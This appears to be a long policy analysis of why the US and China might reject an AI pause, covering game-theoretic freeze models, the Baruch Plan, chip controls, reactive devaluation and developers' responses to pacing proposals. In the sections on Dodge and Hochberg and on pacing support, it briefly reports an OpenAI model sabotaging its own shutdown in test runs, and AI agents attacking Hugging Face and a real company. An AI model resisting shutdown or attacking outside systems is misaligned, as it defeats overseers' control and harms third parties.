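*C* measures how bad losing control of AI would be, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything). *s*, set at 0.85, is the chance that a country avoids catastrophe if it races and wins. *σ* measures uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable, and *q* is the other side's chance of winning if both behave alike.

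With *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 and the example's 70–30 odds, the leader keeps the pause if losing control is at least 0.55 times as bad as winning is good, while the rival's threshold is about 2.6. The rival's threshold is nearly five times as high because it expects to lose anyway and so has less to protect by waiting. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.06 and 1.5. The model treats *C* as a fact that both sides share, so if Chan is right about Chinese beliefs, the model understates the problem.

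The leader can object to a freeze as well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI but keep accumulating chips. The follower starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped completely, because it would have less and less to copy as it drew closer. If it waited a year before secretly resuming, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because it would have far more computing power. The leader therefore has less time to react the longer the freeze lasts, even though the capability gap stays the same. With invented values for the stakes, both countries have reason to keep the freeze for about 19 months.

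The 12-month starting figure is a judgment that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so 19 months is no guide to how long a real pause would last. The mechanism is more plausible than the dates. The rival may see a freeze as permanent second place while the leader sees it as a shrinking safety margin, so a drafter should expect objections from both.

### Gaining less than a rival

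Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether states reject beneficial agreements because a rival would gain more, which is known as the problem of relative gains. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that they do, because a partner may later become an enemy. He wrote a state's satisfaction as its own payoff minus *k* times the amount by which its partner's payoff exceeds its own, where *k* measures how much the state minds being behind. In the example, the freeze adds 10 to the rival's payoff and 35 to the leader's, so the rival's satisfaction changes by 10 − 25*k*. The rival refuses if *k* is above 0.4, even though its own payoff would rise.

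Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this worry about unequal gains matters most when there are only two states. With many, a state that turns down a beneficial deal with one partner falls behind all the others that accept theirs. In Robert Powell's model, published the same year, states have no built-in dislike of being behind. They care only about their own payoffs, but refuse unequal gains if the partner could later use the difference to attack them with little harm to itself. The inequality stops mattering when using force would do the attacker too much harm.

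The three accounts point to different remedies. If Grieco is right, the proposer has to make the gains more equal. Splitting the prize about 67 to 33 would give each country in the example 22.5. Snidal's argument favours bringing in more members, but frontier AI is close to his worst case because the strongest developers are concentrated in two countries. Powell's account suggests limiting what the leader can do with its lead.

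Powell's condition depends on how quickly a lead in AI becomes military power, which is disputed. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a government could deploy a new capability, such as coordinating drone swarms, "in weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disagrees in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He found that electrification changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He acknowledges that AI could be different if it speeds up its own development.

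If Anthropic's argument for keeping a lead is right, it also gives China a strong reason to reject any freeze that leaves it behind. Both governments have less reason to worry about a gap of a few months if Ding is right.

### Who goes first: the Baruch Plan

An agreement that treats the parties equally once it is in full force can still treat them unequally while it is being phased in. The best-known case is the Baruch Plan, which the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed in June 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, told a UN commission that an international authority should own or manage all atomic work that could lead to weapons, starting with uranium, and should license and inspect the rest. Violators would be punished, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them.

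In return, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only after the control system was working. The transition would happen in stages, without fixed dates. In the meantime, the Americans would keep their bombs, while inspectors would survey Soviet uranium and the Soviet Union would have to submit its atomic work to outside control. American scientists would still know how to make more bombs whatever happened.

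Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by proposing the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and, within three months of the ban taking effect, destroy all stocks, which only the United States had. Controls would come later, and the veto would stay.

If Baruch's plan had collapsed halfway, the United States would still have had its bombs, along with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the Soviet Union would have lost time on its own project. If Gromyko's plan had collapsed halfway, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way of knowing whether Soviet scientists were building some. Each government had put the other's hardest step first. The UN commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested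 its first bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether better terms would have saved the Baruch Plan. Larry Gerber argued in 1982 that the plan served to protect American predominance, which implies that a fairer offer had at least not been tried. Barton Bernstein concluded in 1974 that neither government would take the risks that the other required. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) gives reason to doubt that any offer would have worked, since Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb project in August 1945 and wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did.

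The timing was flawed, and a Soviet official could see that from the text. But if Holloway is right, fixing it would have removed a good argument for refusing and still not produced an agreement. Amodei's plan, which puts chip restrictions first and cooperation with China later, is open to much the same complaint about timing.

### Asking for cooperation while denying chips

Lizzi Lee asks what cooperation would look like if the United States keeps restricting China's access to computing power. Her question is another form of the most common Chinese objection, which some Western researchers share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists the chip controls among the factors that have affected cooperation on AI between the two countries. Ding thinks that tighter controls will undermine work on safety, especially if chips become a way to check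 compliance. An inspection system built into American chips would be little use in China if China had no American chips. He adds that the controls might be worth the harm to safety work, but that Anthropic should acknowledge that harm.

The usual reply is that controls delay China's progress. Anthropic argues that closing the loopholes could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It says that companies in a close race would skip safety tests and governments would be afraid to regulate, whereas a large lead would ease that pressure on democracies. It also expects talks with China to go better if the United States is in a stronger position. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) supports the claim about delay, finding that the controls have slowed China substantially but are not an absolute barrier.

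The invented example shows how controls could help to win consent. Suppose they cut China's chance of winning the race from 30 to 20 per cent. Its payoff from racing falls from 4 to −4, and it now prefers the freeze whenever it puts the race risk above 5 per cent, instead of 12.3, although the terms of the freeze are the same. A Chinese official would answer that the Americans made racing worse for China on purpose, and that 8 of the 18 points China now gains from signing only repair that damage. A drafter should therefore do the sum with the controls in place, to predict whether China will sign, and again without them, because that is the baseline China will use to judge whether the deal is fair.

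The controls of late 2026 could change that baseline substantially. China gets nearly a quarter of its computing power by renting it abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to a think-tank estimate in Mint. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin) cites a person familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot, who says the gap between the company's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. A government under this pressure might settle sooner, or it might wait for its own chip industry to develop. Beijing's effective block on imports of Nvidia's H200 suggests that it is willing to accept a shortage for the sake of independence.

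The argument that controls buy time also depends on someone using that time. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a bigger lead was always better. Unless some lead is large enough, buying time is hard to distinguish from preserving the lead, which is how Chinese critics interpret the argument. A proposer who believes that controls buy time could name the lead at which American companies would begin to slow down.

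### Unequal compliance at home

Two parties can sign the same text and end up under different restraints. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) base their case on this in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They argue that American law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own companies ignored it. They say Germany evaded the Versailles Treaty in this way, and the Soviet Union evaded Cold War arms control. Since China is also behind, in their view, it gains by slowing everyone else while it speeds up.

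They don't think inspectors could catch this, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and there is nothing to count. They therefore argue that the United States should deny China chips, tools and talent, and go as fast as it can. They cite estimates that America's hold on these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

The point about American compliance has some support. Anthropic withdrew two models when the Commerce Department sent it a demand in June that Dodge and Hochberg call very vague. But the Chinese government can also control its companies when it wants to. Chan notes that most new public chatbots in China must pass government tests before release. The doubt is therefore whether Beijing would want its companies to comply. If it didn't, no Chinese court would compel compliance.

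The Soviet record is more mixed than they suggest. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme in breach of the 1972 ban, which had no inspections. But it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which put inspectors on site. The United States accused Russia of breaking that treaty in 2014, 13 years after the inspections ended.

Imperfect inspection can deter cheating. In Gan's example, a successful secret breakout is worth 3.2 to the cheat, keeping the agreement 2.5, and getting caught in time only 1.0. A 32 per cent chance of getting caught in time therefore makes cheating no better than complying. But at those odds a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, and few defence ministries would be comfortable with that. Dodge and Hochberg's argument about the legal brief and the phishing campaign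 is stronger against a ban on particular uses than against a cap on computing power, which limits equipment. Their own policy of denial also depends on tracking that equipment. They admit that smugglers and cloud customers already get around the chip controls, so denial has the same weakness that they see in a treaty.

Their claim that China strongly prefers AI arms control fits China's calls for global governance, but not its response to pacing. Trump adviser David Sacks opposes an agreement because he says China has "already rejected" a slowdown, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). A critic can't easily argue both that China wants limits as a trap and that it has rejected them.

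The half-life estimate also weakens their argument. If American control over chips will fade, the United States will get its best terms while it still has that control, unless it expects to win outright first. They also report that an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 test runs when it wasn't explicitly told to allow shutdown, and in 7 when it was. They treat this as a sign of danger but leave that danger out of their comparison of a treaty with a race.

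The remaining disagreement is about probability. Suppose, to extend the invented example, that a leader gets 0 if its rival cheats successfully. It gets 71 if the rival complies and 36 from an open race, so it should sign if it puts the chance of successful cheating below about 49 per cent. Dodge and Hochberg put the chance that a treaty would really limit autocracies at "essentially zero". Anyone who shares that estimate would refuse, and only evidence about detection could change their answer.

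Chinese commentators make the same accusation in reverse. In Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says of the American firms that "no company will actually slow down" and that each wants the others to slow while it keeps going. Ma is speculating about motives, but American companies do have more room to hide progress. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competing AI firms, the longer a firm's progress stays hidden, the larger the lead it can build before rivals respond, and the more tempted it is to break a pacing deal.

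### What a slowdown would do to the American lead

Trump's objection and part of Dodge and Hochberg's depend on how much ground China would gain if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated in December 2026 that the American lead would be about twice as long if China could not follow American work. The estimate starts from computing power, of which leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much as Chinese ones. On past trends, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about half. ChinaTalk thinks following helps China somewhat more than that, since a Chinese laboratory can also wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less.

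On these estimates, limiting compute or the use of AI to automate AI research would probably shrink the American lead without ending it, while longer testing before release might widen it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies. The estimates also imply that China can't be sure of gaining much from an American slowdown.

Copying may be starting to account for less of China's progress, though. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasts, China should fall further behind, and American companies would have more room to slow down. But longer testing would then do less to hold China back, since its developers would already have lost most of what they copied. ChinaTalk doubts the defences will hold completely. Companies can hide a model's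 reasoning, but a customer using the model to write software still sees the code and the actions the model takes, and can train another model on them.

Gan's model suggests that slowing down is much safer for the leader than stopping. A leader that halts completely loses its lead after 12 months, but one that keeps even 0.86 per cent of its computing power on capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed, is never overtaken, although its lead shrinks. The model assumes that the follower depends heavily on copying, so it isn't independent evidence for ChinaTalk's estimate. If Chinese developers need American work less than Gan and ChinaTalk assume, the leader would have to keep up a faster pace to stay ahead.

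## Separating distrust of the proposer from objections to the terms

A government may refuse an agreement because a rival proposed it, even if the agreement would leave it better off. Psychologists use the term "reactive devaluation" for people's tendency to rate an offer lower when it comes from an adversary than when the same offer comes from someone else. Better terms can resolve an objection to the terms, but they may not win over a government that distrusts the proposer. A drafter therefore needs some idea of whether a rejection reflects the terms or distrust of the proposer.

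### What the experiments found

Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger proposed the idea in 1988. In the best-known test, researchers asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for both superpowers to make drastic cuts in their nuclear weapons. Everyone heard the same plan, but the researchers attributed it to different sources. When they attributed it to President Reagan, 90 per cent thought the plan favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The figure was 80 per cent for a group of unspecified policy analysts and 44 per cent for the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

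Most of that gap came from attributing the plan to the rival. Compared with attributing it to the analysts, Gorbachev's name lowered support by 36 points, while Reagan's raised it by 10.

A proposal can lose appeal once it is offered, even when the proposer is not a foreign adversary. When Stanford University was deciding whether to sell its South African assets in protest at apartheid, students rated the plan it eventually chose higher when it was hypothetical than after the university announced it. Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, reported that negotiators also tend to judge a proposal more harshly once the other side has offered it.

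Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) used real peace plans in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*. In their first study, Jewish Israelis rated an Israeli-written plan lower when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government. In the second, Jewish and Arab Israelis both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed the other side had written it. Jewish hawks, unlike Jewish doves, also thought a proposal from the dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for Israelis and good for their adversaries.

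The hawks' reaction suggests that a proposal from a domestic political opponent can provoke the same response as one from a foreign enemy. The White House later supported a step much like Amodei's embedded evaluators under its own label, which may be another example.

A later experiment found the effect again, though it was fairly small. Grant and colleagues (2022), in *Lingua Franca as a Hidden Barrier to Conflict Resolution*, gave 307 Jewish Israelis a five-point proposal on security cooperation, varying its language (Hebrew or English) and which delegation the title named as its author. On a scale from 1 to 9, readers rated the proposal 5.78 for Israel's interests when the title named the Israeli delegation and 5.09 when it named the Palestinian one, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The sample was more secular, educated and left-wing than the Jewish Israeli population,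 which may have reduced the effect, although it did not vary with political views within the sample.

The language of the text mattered more than who proposed it. Readers who saw the proposal in English, their second language, rated it 4.86, against 5.93 for those who read it in Hebrew. English lowered the ratings of both delegations' versions by about a point. If Chinese readers respond in the same way, an American who sends a draft to Beijing only in English may lose more goodwill because of the language than because the draft is American.

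Not every study supports this. Malhotra and Ginges (2010), in *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements*, telephoned 450 Israelis about the Geneva Accords, a peace plan negotiated by unofficial Israeli and Palestinian delegations. They asked people to imagine polls showing that most Palestinians supported the plan, or that most opposed it. About 48 per cent of Israelis said they would vote for the plan in the first case and 52 per cent in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study tested whether a rival's support puts people off, rather than a rival's authorship, and the test was weak because the imaginary polls only slightly changed what people believed about Palestinian opinion.

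None of these experiments was about AI. There is no known survey experiment from 2025 or 2026 that attributes the same AI agreement to different sponsors. The closest data come from *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about their trust in the major powers and their attitudes to military AI. But low trust doesn't show how much naming the United States or China as the sponsor would reduce support for a particular agreement.

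Such an experiment needs a version without a named sponsor. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation of AI, and Americans had no clear preference, while people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. Chinese respondents might therefore give an American proposal a low rating partly because they dislike international rules from anyone.

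### When it is reasonable to discount a rival's offer

The experiments show that an author's name changes opinions, but not that the change is always a mistake. Suppose a draft agreement requires developers to give inspectors "reasonable access" to their models. The clause is vague. Inspectors might use it only to check compliance, or they might use it to copy trade secrets. In this invented example, the clause is worth 10 to the reader's side if it is harmless and costs 20 if it is harmful. With *p* as the probability of harm, the expected value is

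10 × (1 − *p*) − 20 × *p* = 10 − 30*p*.

A reader who thinks an ally wrote the clause puts the probability of harm at 0.2 and expects a gain of 4. If the same reader is told that a rival wrote it, the estimate rises to 0.6 and the reader expects a loss of 8. The break-even probability is one third, so the reader accepts the clause from the ally and refuses the same clause from the rival. Neither decision is irrational if the probabilities reflect how the ally and the rival have behaved before.

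Malhotra and Ginges point out that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, they can reasonably take an adversary's support as a bad sign. They quote Floyd Spence, an American congressman, who said of the SALT negotiations that the Russians would accept only a treaty in their own interest, and that such a treaty could not be in America's. Spence was right about what the Russians would accept, but his conclusion follows only if every gain for one side is a loss for the other, which isn't true of an agreement that lowers the risk of a catastrophe for both.

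Distrust between Washington and Beijing has some basis in experience. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Wire China about former American officials who tried talking to China and concluded that it would take advantage of any deal. He replied that the United States had made nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union without trusting it. Mallaby supported the chip controls in 2023, but he now says that anyone subject to them would naturally see them as aggression.

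A reader can also reason correctly from a bad estimate. Mallaby's friends in the Biden administration had led him to expect that people in China cared little about AI safety. But in about 30 conversations on AI during eight days there in 2026, people kept raising safety without prompting. He doesn't claim that this settles the matter, and the translator of his book warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but going faster. Still, an American official who had assumed complete indifference in China would have reason to lower their estimate of harm a little.

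Reasonable caution probably can't explain all of the experimental results. Malhotra and Ginges cite research in which negotiators devalued offers even when the terms left little or no room for interpretation, or when the offer came from someone who wasn't their opponent. A careful reader has much less reason to suspect a clear text from a neutral party.

The example also suggests a way to make progress without first building trust. If a narrower clause let inspectors see test results but not the model itself, the loss from a harmful use might fall from 20 to 5. The break-even probability would then rise to two thirds, so the reader who still put the chance of harm at 0.6 would expect a gain of 1.

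### Refusing an offer to satisfy people at home

Officials may find a proposal acceptable and still reject it because accepting would look weak. The Chinese government has presented its trade war with the United States as part of a national struggle that goes back to the Opium War. This helped build public support for the costs but made concessions harder to defend at home. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade with United States* reports that, in a survey of 2,506 people between October 2025 and January 2026, the Chinese public expected the United States to treat China as an equal trading partner. The survey was about trade, but an official in Beijing would probably expect a similar reaction to an AI agreement that appeared to confirm American leadership.

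People do pay attention to opinion on their own side. In Malhotra and Ginges's experiment, 57 per cent of Israelis would vote for the Geneva Accords when they imagined that most other Israelis supported them, compared with 39 per cent when they imagined that most opposed them. A leader who tries to please the public by denouncing a plan may therefore make the public more hostile to it, and a later reversal harder.

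This explanation is easy to overuse because almost any refusal pleases somebody. Trump attacked the pacing plan less than a week before his administration announced a dialogue with China. The attack could have been aimed at his supporters, but he could equally have been sincere in both opposing a slowdown and favouring talks.

### What evidence would tell the explanations apart

The explanations predict different results when a drafter changes one thing at a time. The table includes a plain objection to the terms for comparison.

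| Reason for refusal | Change the author's name | Make a vague clause precise | Ask in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias against the author | The rating rises | The gap between a rival's version and a neutral one remains | The rating stays low |
| Reasonable suspicion of the author | The rating rises | The gap shrinks | The rating stays low unless private contact brings new evidence |
| Audience at home | The official's own opinion hardly changes, but accepting in public becomes easier | Little changes unless the new wording looks better at home | The official is much more positive |
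| Objection to the terms | The rating stays low | The rating rises only if the change fixes the disputed clause | The official raises the same objection |

Replacing a rival's name with a neutral one can't by itself separate bias from reasonable suspicion, because either would raise the draft's rating. A more informative test uses two drafts, one vague and one precise, each shown under both names. If the rival's name lowers the rating of the vague draft by 20 points and of the precise one by 5, readers were mostly worried about how the rival would use the vague wording. If it lowers both ratings by 20 points, clearer wording won't help much. The cause could be bias, but readers might also understand a clause and still expect the rival to break it. Offering stronger inspection would help test whether that expectation is the cause.

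Private conversations are harder to interpret. An official may be polite to a visitor and mean nothing by it, or may exaggerate domestic pressure to win a concession. A private statement is better evidence if making it puts the speaker at a disadvantage, such as when an official names the clause the government could accept.

### The Fudan centre's reading of Anthropic's June proposal

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on AI systems that develop their own successors. The company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes the company's conditions: several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped.

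Thirteen days later the AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published an analysis of Anthropic's motives and terms. Much of Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) concerns the company's interests:

- Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing three days before the report, soon after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. The figures it used to show danger, such as its model Claude writing over 80 per cent of its merged code, would also impress investors.
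- A pause could raise barriers to new competitors and prolong Anthropic's advantage.
- Amodei had not signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, and Anthropic released two new models five days after proposing this one.
- The company had reportedly sent six engineers to the US National Security Agency, where they helped to design offensive cyber operations.

The centre's objections to the terms are that laboratories can train models in secret, that no independent body exists to verify a pause, and that several generations of models would appear while governments negotiated. It adds that no agreement could cover the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups working on AI, and that Anthropic had shown only a "vague willingness" to take part itself.

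If the same text had come from a Chinese university, the points about the listing, the 2023 letter and the National Security Agency would disappear. The objections about secrecy, missing inspectors and slow negotiations would remain, and Anthropic itself had conceded that AI is harder to verify than nuclear weapons. The complaint about new competitors would also partly remain, because a freeze helps whoever is ahead, regardless of who proposes it.

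The two sets of objections carry quite different weight. The centre's facts about the stock-market listing show that Anthropic had a commercial interest in looking safe and capable, but not that it was insincere. A developer risks little by proposing a pause that depends on everyone else's agreement, so the proposal is also weak evidence of good faith. Amodei, who refused to sign in 2023, may have changed his mind as models improved. The objection about coverage is also weaker than it sounds. Many start-ups and universities work on AI, but Goldstein notes that a few firms dominate the design and manufacture of the chips that a frontier developer needs.

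The engineers at the National Security Agency matter more to a Chinese reader, because they are relevant to a particular term. If American companies or agencies helped to inspect Chinese laboratories, what they learned might be useful for hacking those laboratories. That suspicion would raise *p* for a clause on inspection, but hardly at all for a clause requiring everyone to stop on the same day. Similarly, Anthropic was vague about its willingness to join. If the company had stated exactly when it would stop, and let others check, its reasons for proposing the pause would have mattered less.

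Some Americans distrust Anthropic too. The Fudan paper relies heavily on American critics, including David Sacks, who accused the company of using fear to suppress cheaper open-source rivals, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called its approach "fear-based marketing". Goldstein, who supports Anthropic's warning, similarly questions China's motives. He says its interest in safeguards is largely a wish "to dull the U.S. edge", but offers no evidence for this. For both his remark and the Fudan centre's suspicions, a drafter should ask which clause would let a party with the suspected motive do damage.

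Comparing June with September gives some evidence that the terms mattered as well as the proposer. According to Goldstein, Anthropic's June analysis never used the word "China". The Fudan response warned that a corporate pause could become a tool of competition between states, but did not say that its terms singled out China. Amodei's September essay did single out China, and containment became the main charge in Global Times. The comparison is rough because a university centre and a state newspaper write differently, but dislike of Anthropic is unlikely to explain the whole September reaction.

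### Testing a draft with the author's name changed

Before publishing a proposal, a drafter can run a small version of these experiments:

1. Recruit readers who resemble the people likely to reject it, such as retired officials, academics and company lawyers from the rival country.
2. Prepare copies that differ only in the author's name. One carries the real name, another carries none, and a third might name a group of policy analysts.
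3. Give each reader one copy, chosen at random, in the reader's own language.
4. Ask how good the proposal is for the reader's side and for the other side, which clause is worst, and how someone might abuse it.
5. Ask who wrote it, to find out whether the reader noticed the name or guessed it. Grant and colleagues removed 12 people who failed a check on the text's topic and source.

If readers dislike every copy, the drafter should work on the terms. If they dislike only the copy with the real name, the drafter can start with the clauses where their answers about abuse changed with the name. Those clauses are probably vague, so the drafter can tighten them and repeat the test with new readers.

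With few readers, the scores can reveal only large effects. About 15 readers per copy would usually be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the Gorbachev survey. Detecting an effect the size of Grant and colleagues' would take about 140, and few drafters can recruit that many retired Chinese officials. With a dozen readers, the comments on particular clauses will be more useful than the average scores.

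Some proposals can also be recognized by their terms. Taking Amodei's name off a plan that keeps chips from China would not hide its source, so the drafter would have to test the other clauses separately. Removing a name is safer than using a false one, because a draft falsely attributed to the Chinese government could leak and cause the kind of rejection the test was meant to prevent. It is also safer to tell readers afterwards what was changed.

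If officials still object much more to the named copy than to the unnamed one after the wording has been made precise, further editing is unlikely to close that gap. Because officials will eventually see the proposer's real name, the drafter should consider a messenger they trust more.

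## Why AI developers reject limits proposed by others

A developer has good reason to look closely at a safety rule that a competitor drafted, because a rule worded the same for everyone can still burden one firm far more than another. The competitor may have intended the difference or created it by accident, and the firm that objects can rarely prove which.

### How one rule can cost competitors different amounts

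In this invented example, a law requires every developer, whatever its size, to pay $10 million for a yearly safety audit. The table compares that flat cost with two alternatives.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Each firm pays for its own audit | $10 million (0.1% of revenue) | $10 million (20%) |
| Firms share the total by revenue | $19.9 million (0.2%) | $0.1 million (0.2%) |
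| Firms below $500 million are exempt | $10 million (0.1%) | Nothing |

The flat cost could make the large firm richer. If the small firm closes and all its customers move to the large one, the large firm gains $50 million in revenue. It comes out ahead if more than 20 per cent of that revenue is profit. Sharing the cost by revenue removes this advantage, though the large firm may resent paying for its competitor's audit. Exempting firms with revenue below $500 million is simpler, but a firm just above that threshold would owe 2 per cent of its revenue.

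Real inspections can cost much more. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. A small developer would need a smaller team, but someone would still have to examine its training process and test its models.

The threshold at which a rule applies can favour either leaders or followers. If it is set at the top of the field, it binds the leaders and lets everyone else catch up. A threshold that the leaders passed a year ago may favour them if the rule exempts models already on sale, because followers must then meet requirements that the leaders' models did not. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a threshold that combined computing power with revenue or research spending, which would spare small firms, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War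 playbook*.

Rules on releasing models affect open-weight developers most. These developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for anyone to download and change, while closed developers keep the weights and sell access. Xataka's *Frenar la IA suena a proteger a la humanidad* points out that the owner of a closed model controls every copy and can certify its safeguards, whereas anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. Anthropic could comply with a rule that safeguards must stay in place, but DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight developer, might be unable to.

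Whether the rule is unfair to open-weight developers depends on what the model can do. The developer's inability to recall the model is a good reason for the rule if the model could help someone shut down a hospital. If it has no dangerous abilities, the rule mainly protects closed developers' sales. A capability threshold could separate the two cases, but it would exempt open-weight developers only briefly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones.

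### Refusing the EU's code of practice

In July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The code gave companies that make such models a recognised way to show they were complying with their existing duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Meta refused to sign any of Europe's AI code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an overreach. Saying that xAI rejected the code would therefore be misleading, because it accepted the chapter on dangerous models.

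The law's duties took effect in August 2025 whether or not a company had signed the code, so Meta and xAI had to show compliance in other ways. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models a year later. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Mistral, a French open-weight developer, signed too, so publishing weights doesn't by itself make a company refuse.

Meta and xAI had both been more willing at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. They joined voluntary commitments under which each company would decide what level of risk was intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The commitments were easy to accept, since each company chose its own limits and faced no fine for missing them. Even so, Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, made the same public promise as its American competitors.

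### Who supported pacing, and how far

Employees were the first to support pacing. By 30 July 2026, 1,178 people at frontier laboratories had signed the letter asking the US government to support pacing, according to Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026). Their signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

When Amodei published his essay in September, the heads of three rival companies backed it to different degrees. Sam Altman agreed with pacing AI development and said OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought "the direction is correct" but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. He linked the essay to his own plan for an industry standards body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate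 a slowdown. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reposted an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models.

None of the three promised to slow down by a stated amount, and neither did Amodei. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to let outsiders watch.

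David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, replied on 13 September that Altman and Amodei should "go ahead" and slow down. He wrote that they held a duopoly at the frontier, so they didn't need anyone's permission. He added that the companies already had commercial reasons for caution, since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to lawsuits and customers dislike unpredictable models. If they made regulation a condition of slowing down, he would take their appeal as a bid to control the rules. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes the post at length.

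Both companies have slowed some of their work. OpenAI said in August that it had temporarily slowed scaling after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes a post from the end of November in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. Sacks was right that companies can act alone, but six weeks is a small part of the extra year or two that Amodei believes would substantially reduce the danger. Altman said that the slowdown had hurt OpenAI's competitive position, and a longer one would presumably hurt it more.

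The duopoly that Sacks described also looked less secure within a month. In October Meta released two models that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said had reached the frontier. A slowdown by two of three leading companies would still reduce the number of risky training runs, but the two would lose customers to the third and might soon abandon the slowdown. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, overstates this weakness by comparing a voluntary slowdown to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link.

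### Meta and Nvidia

In a post on X a few days after Amodei's essay, Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that every laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, because it faces "significant liability" for harm and people won't use agents that disobey them. Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months for safety work. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

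Lawsuits are a weak safeguard against the largest harms. A court can't take more from a company than the company owns, so a laboratory worth $20 billion has little financial reason to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $500 billion in damage more than the same chance of causing $20 billion. Courts also impose liability only after harm has occurred. Meta was already exposed to liability in early August, when its model Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a real company during a safety test, as Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg* reports.

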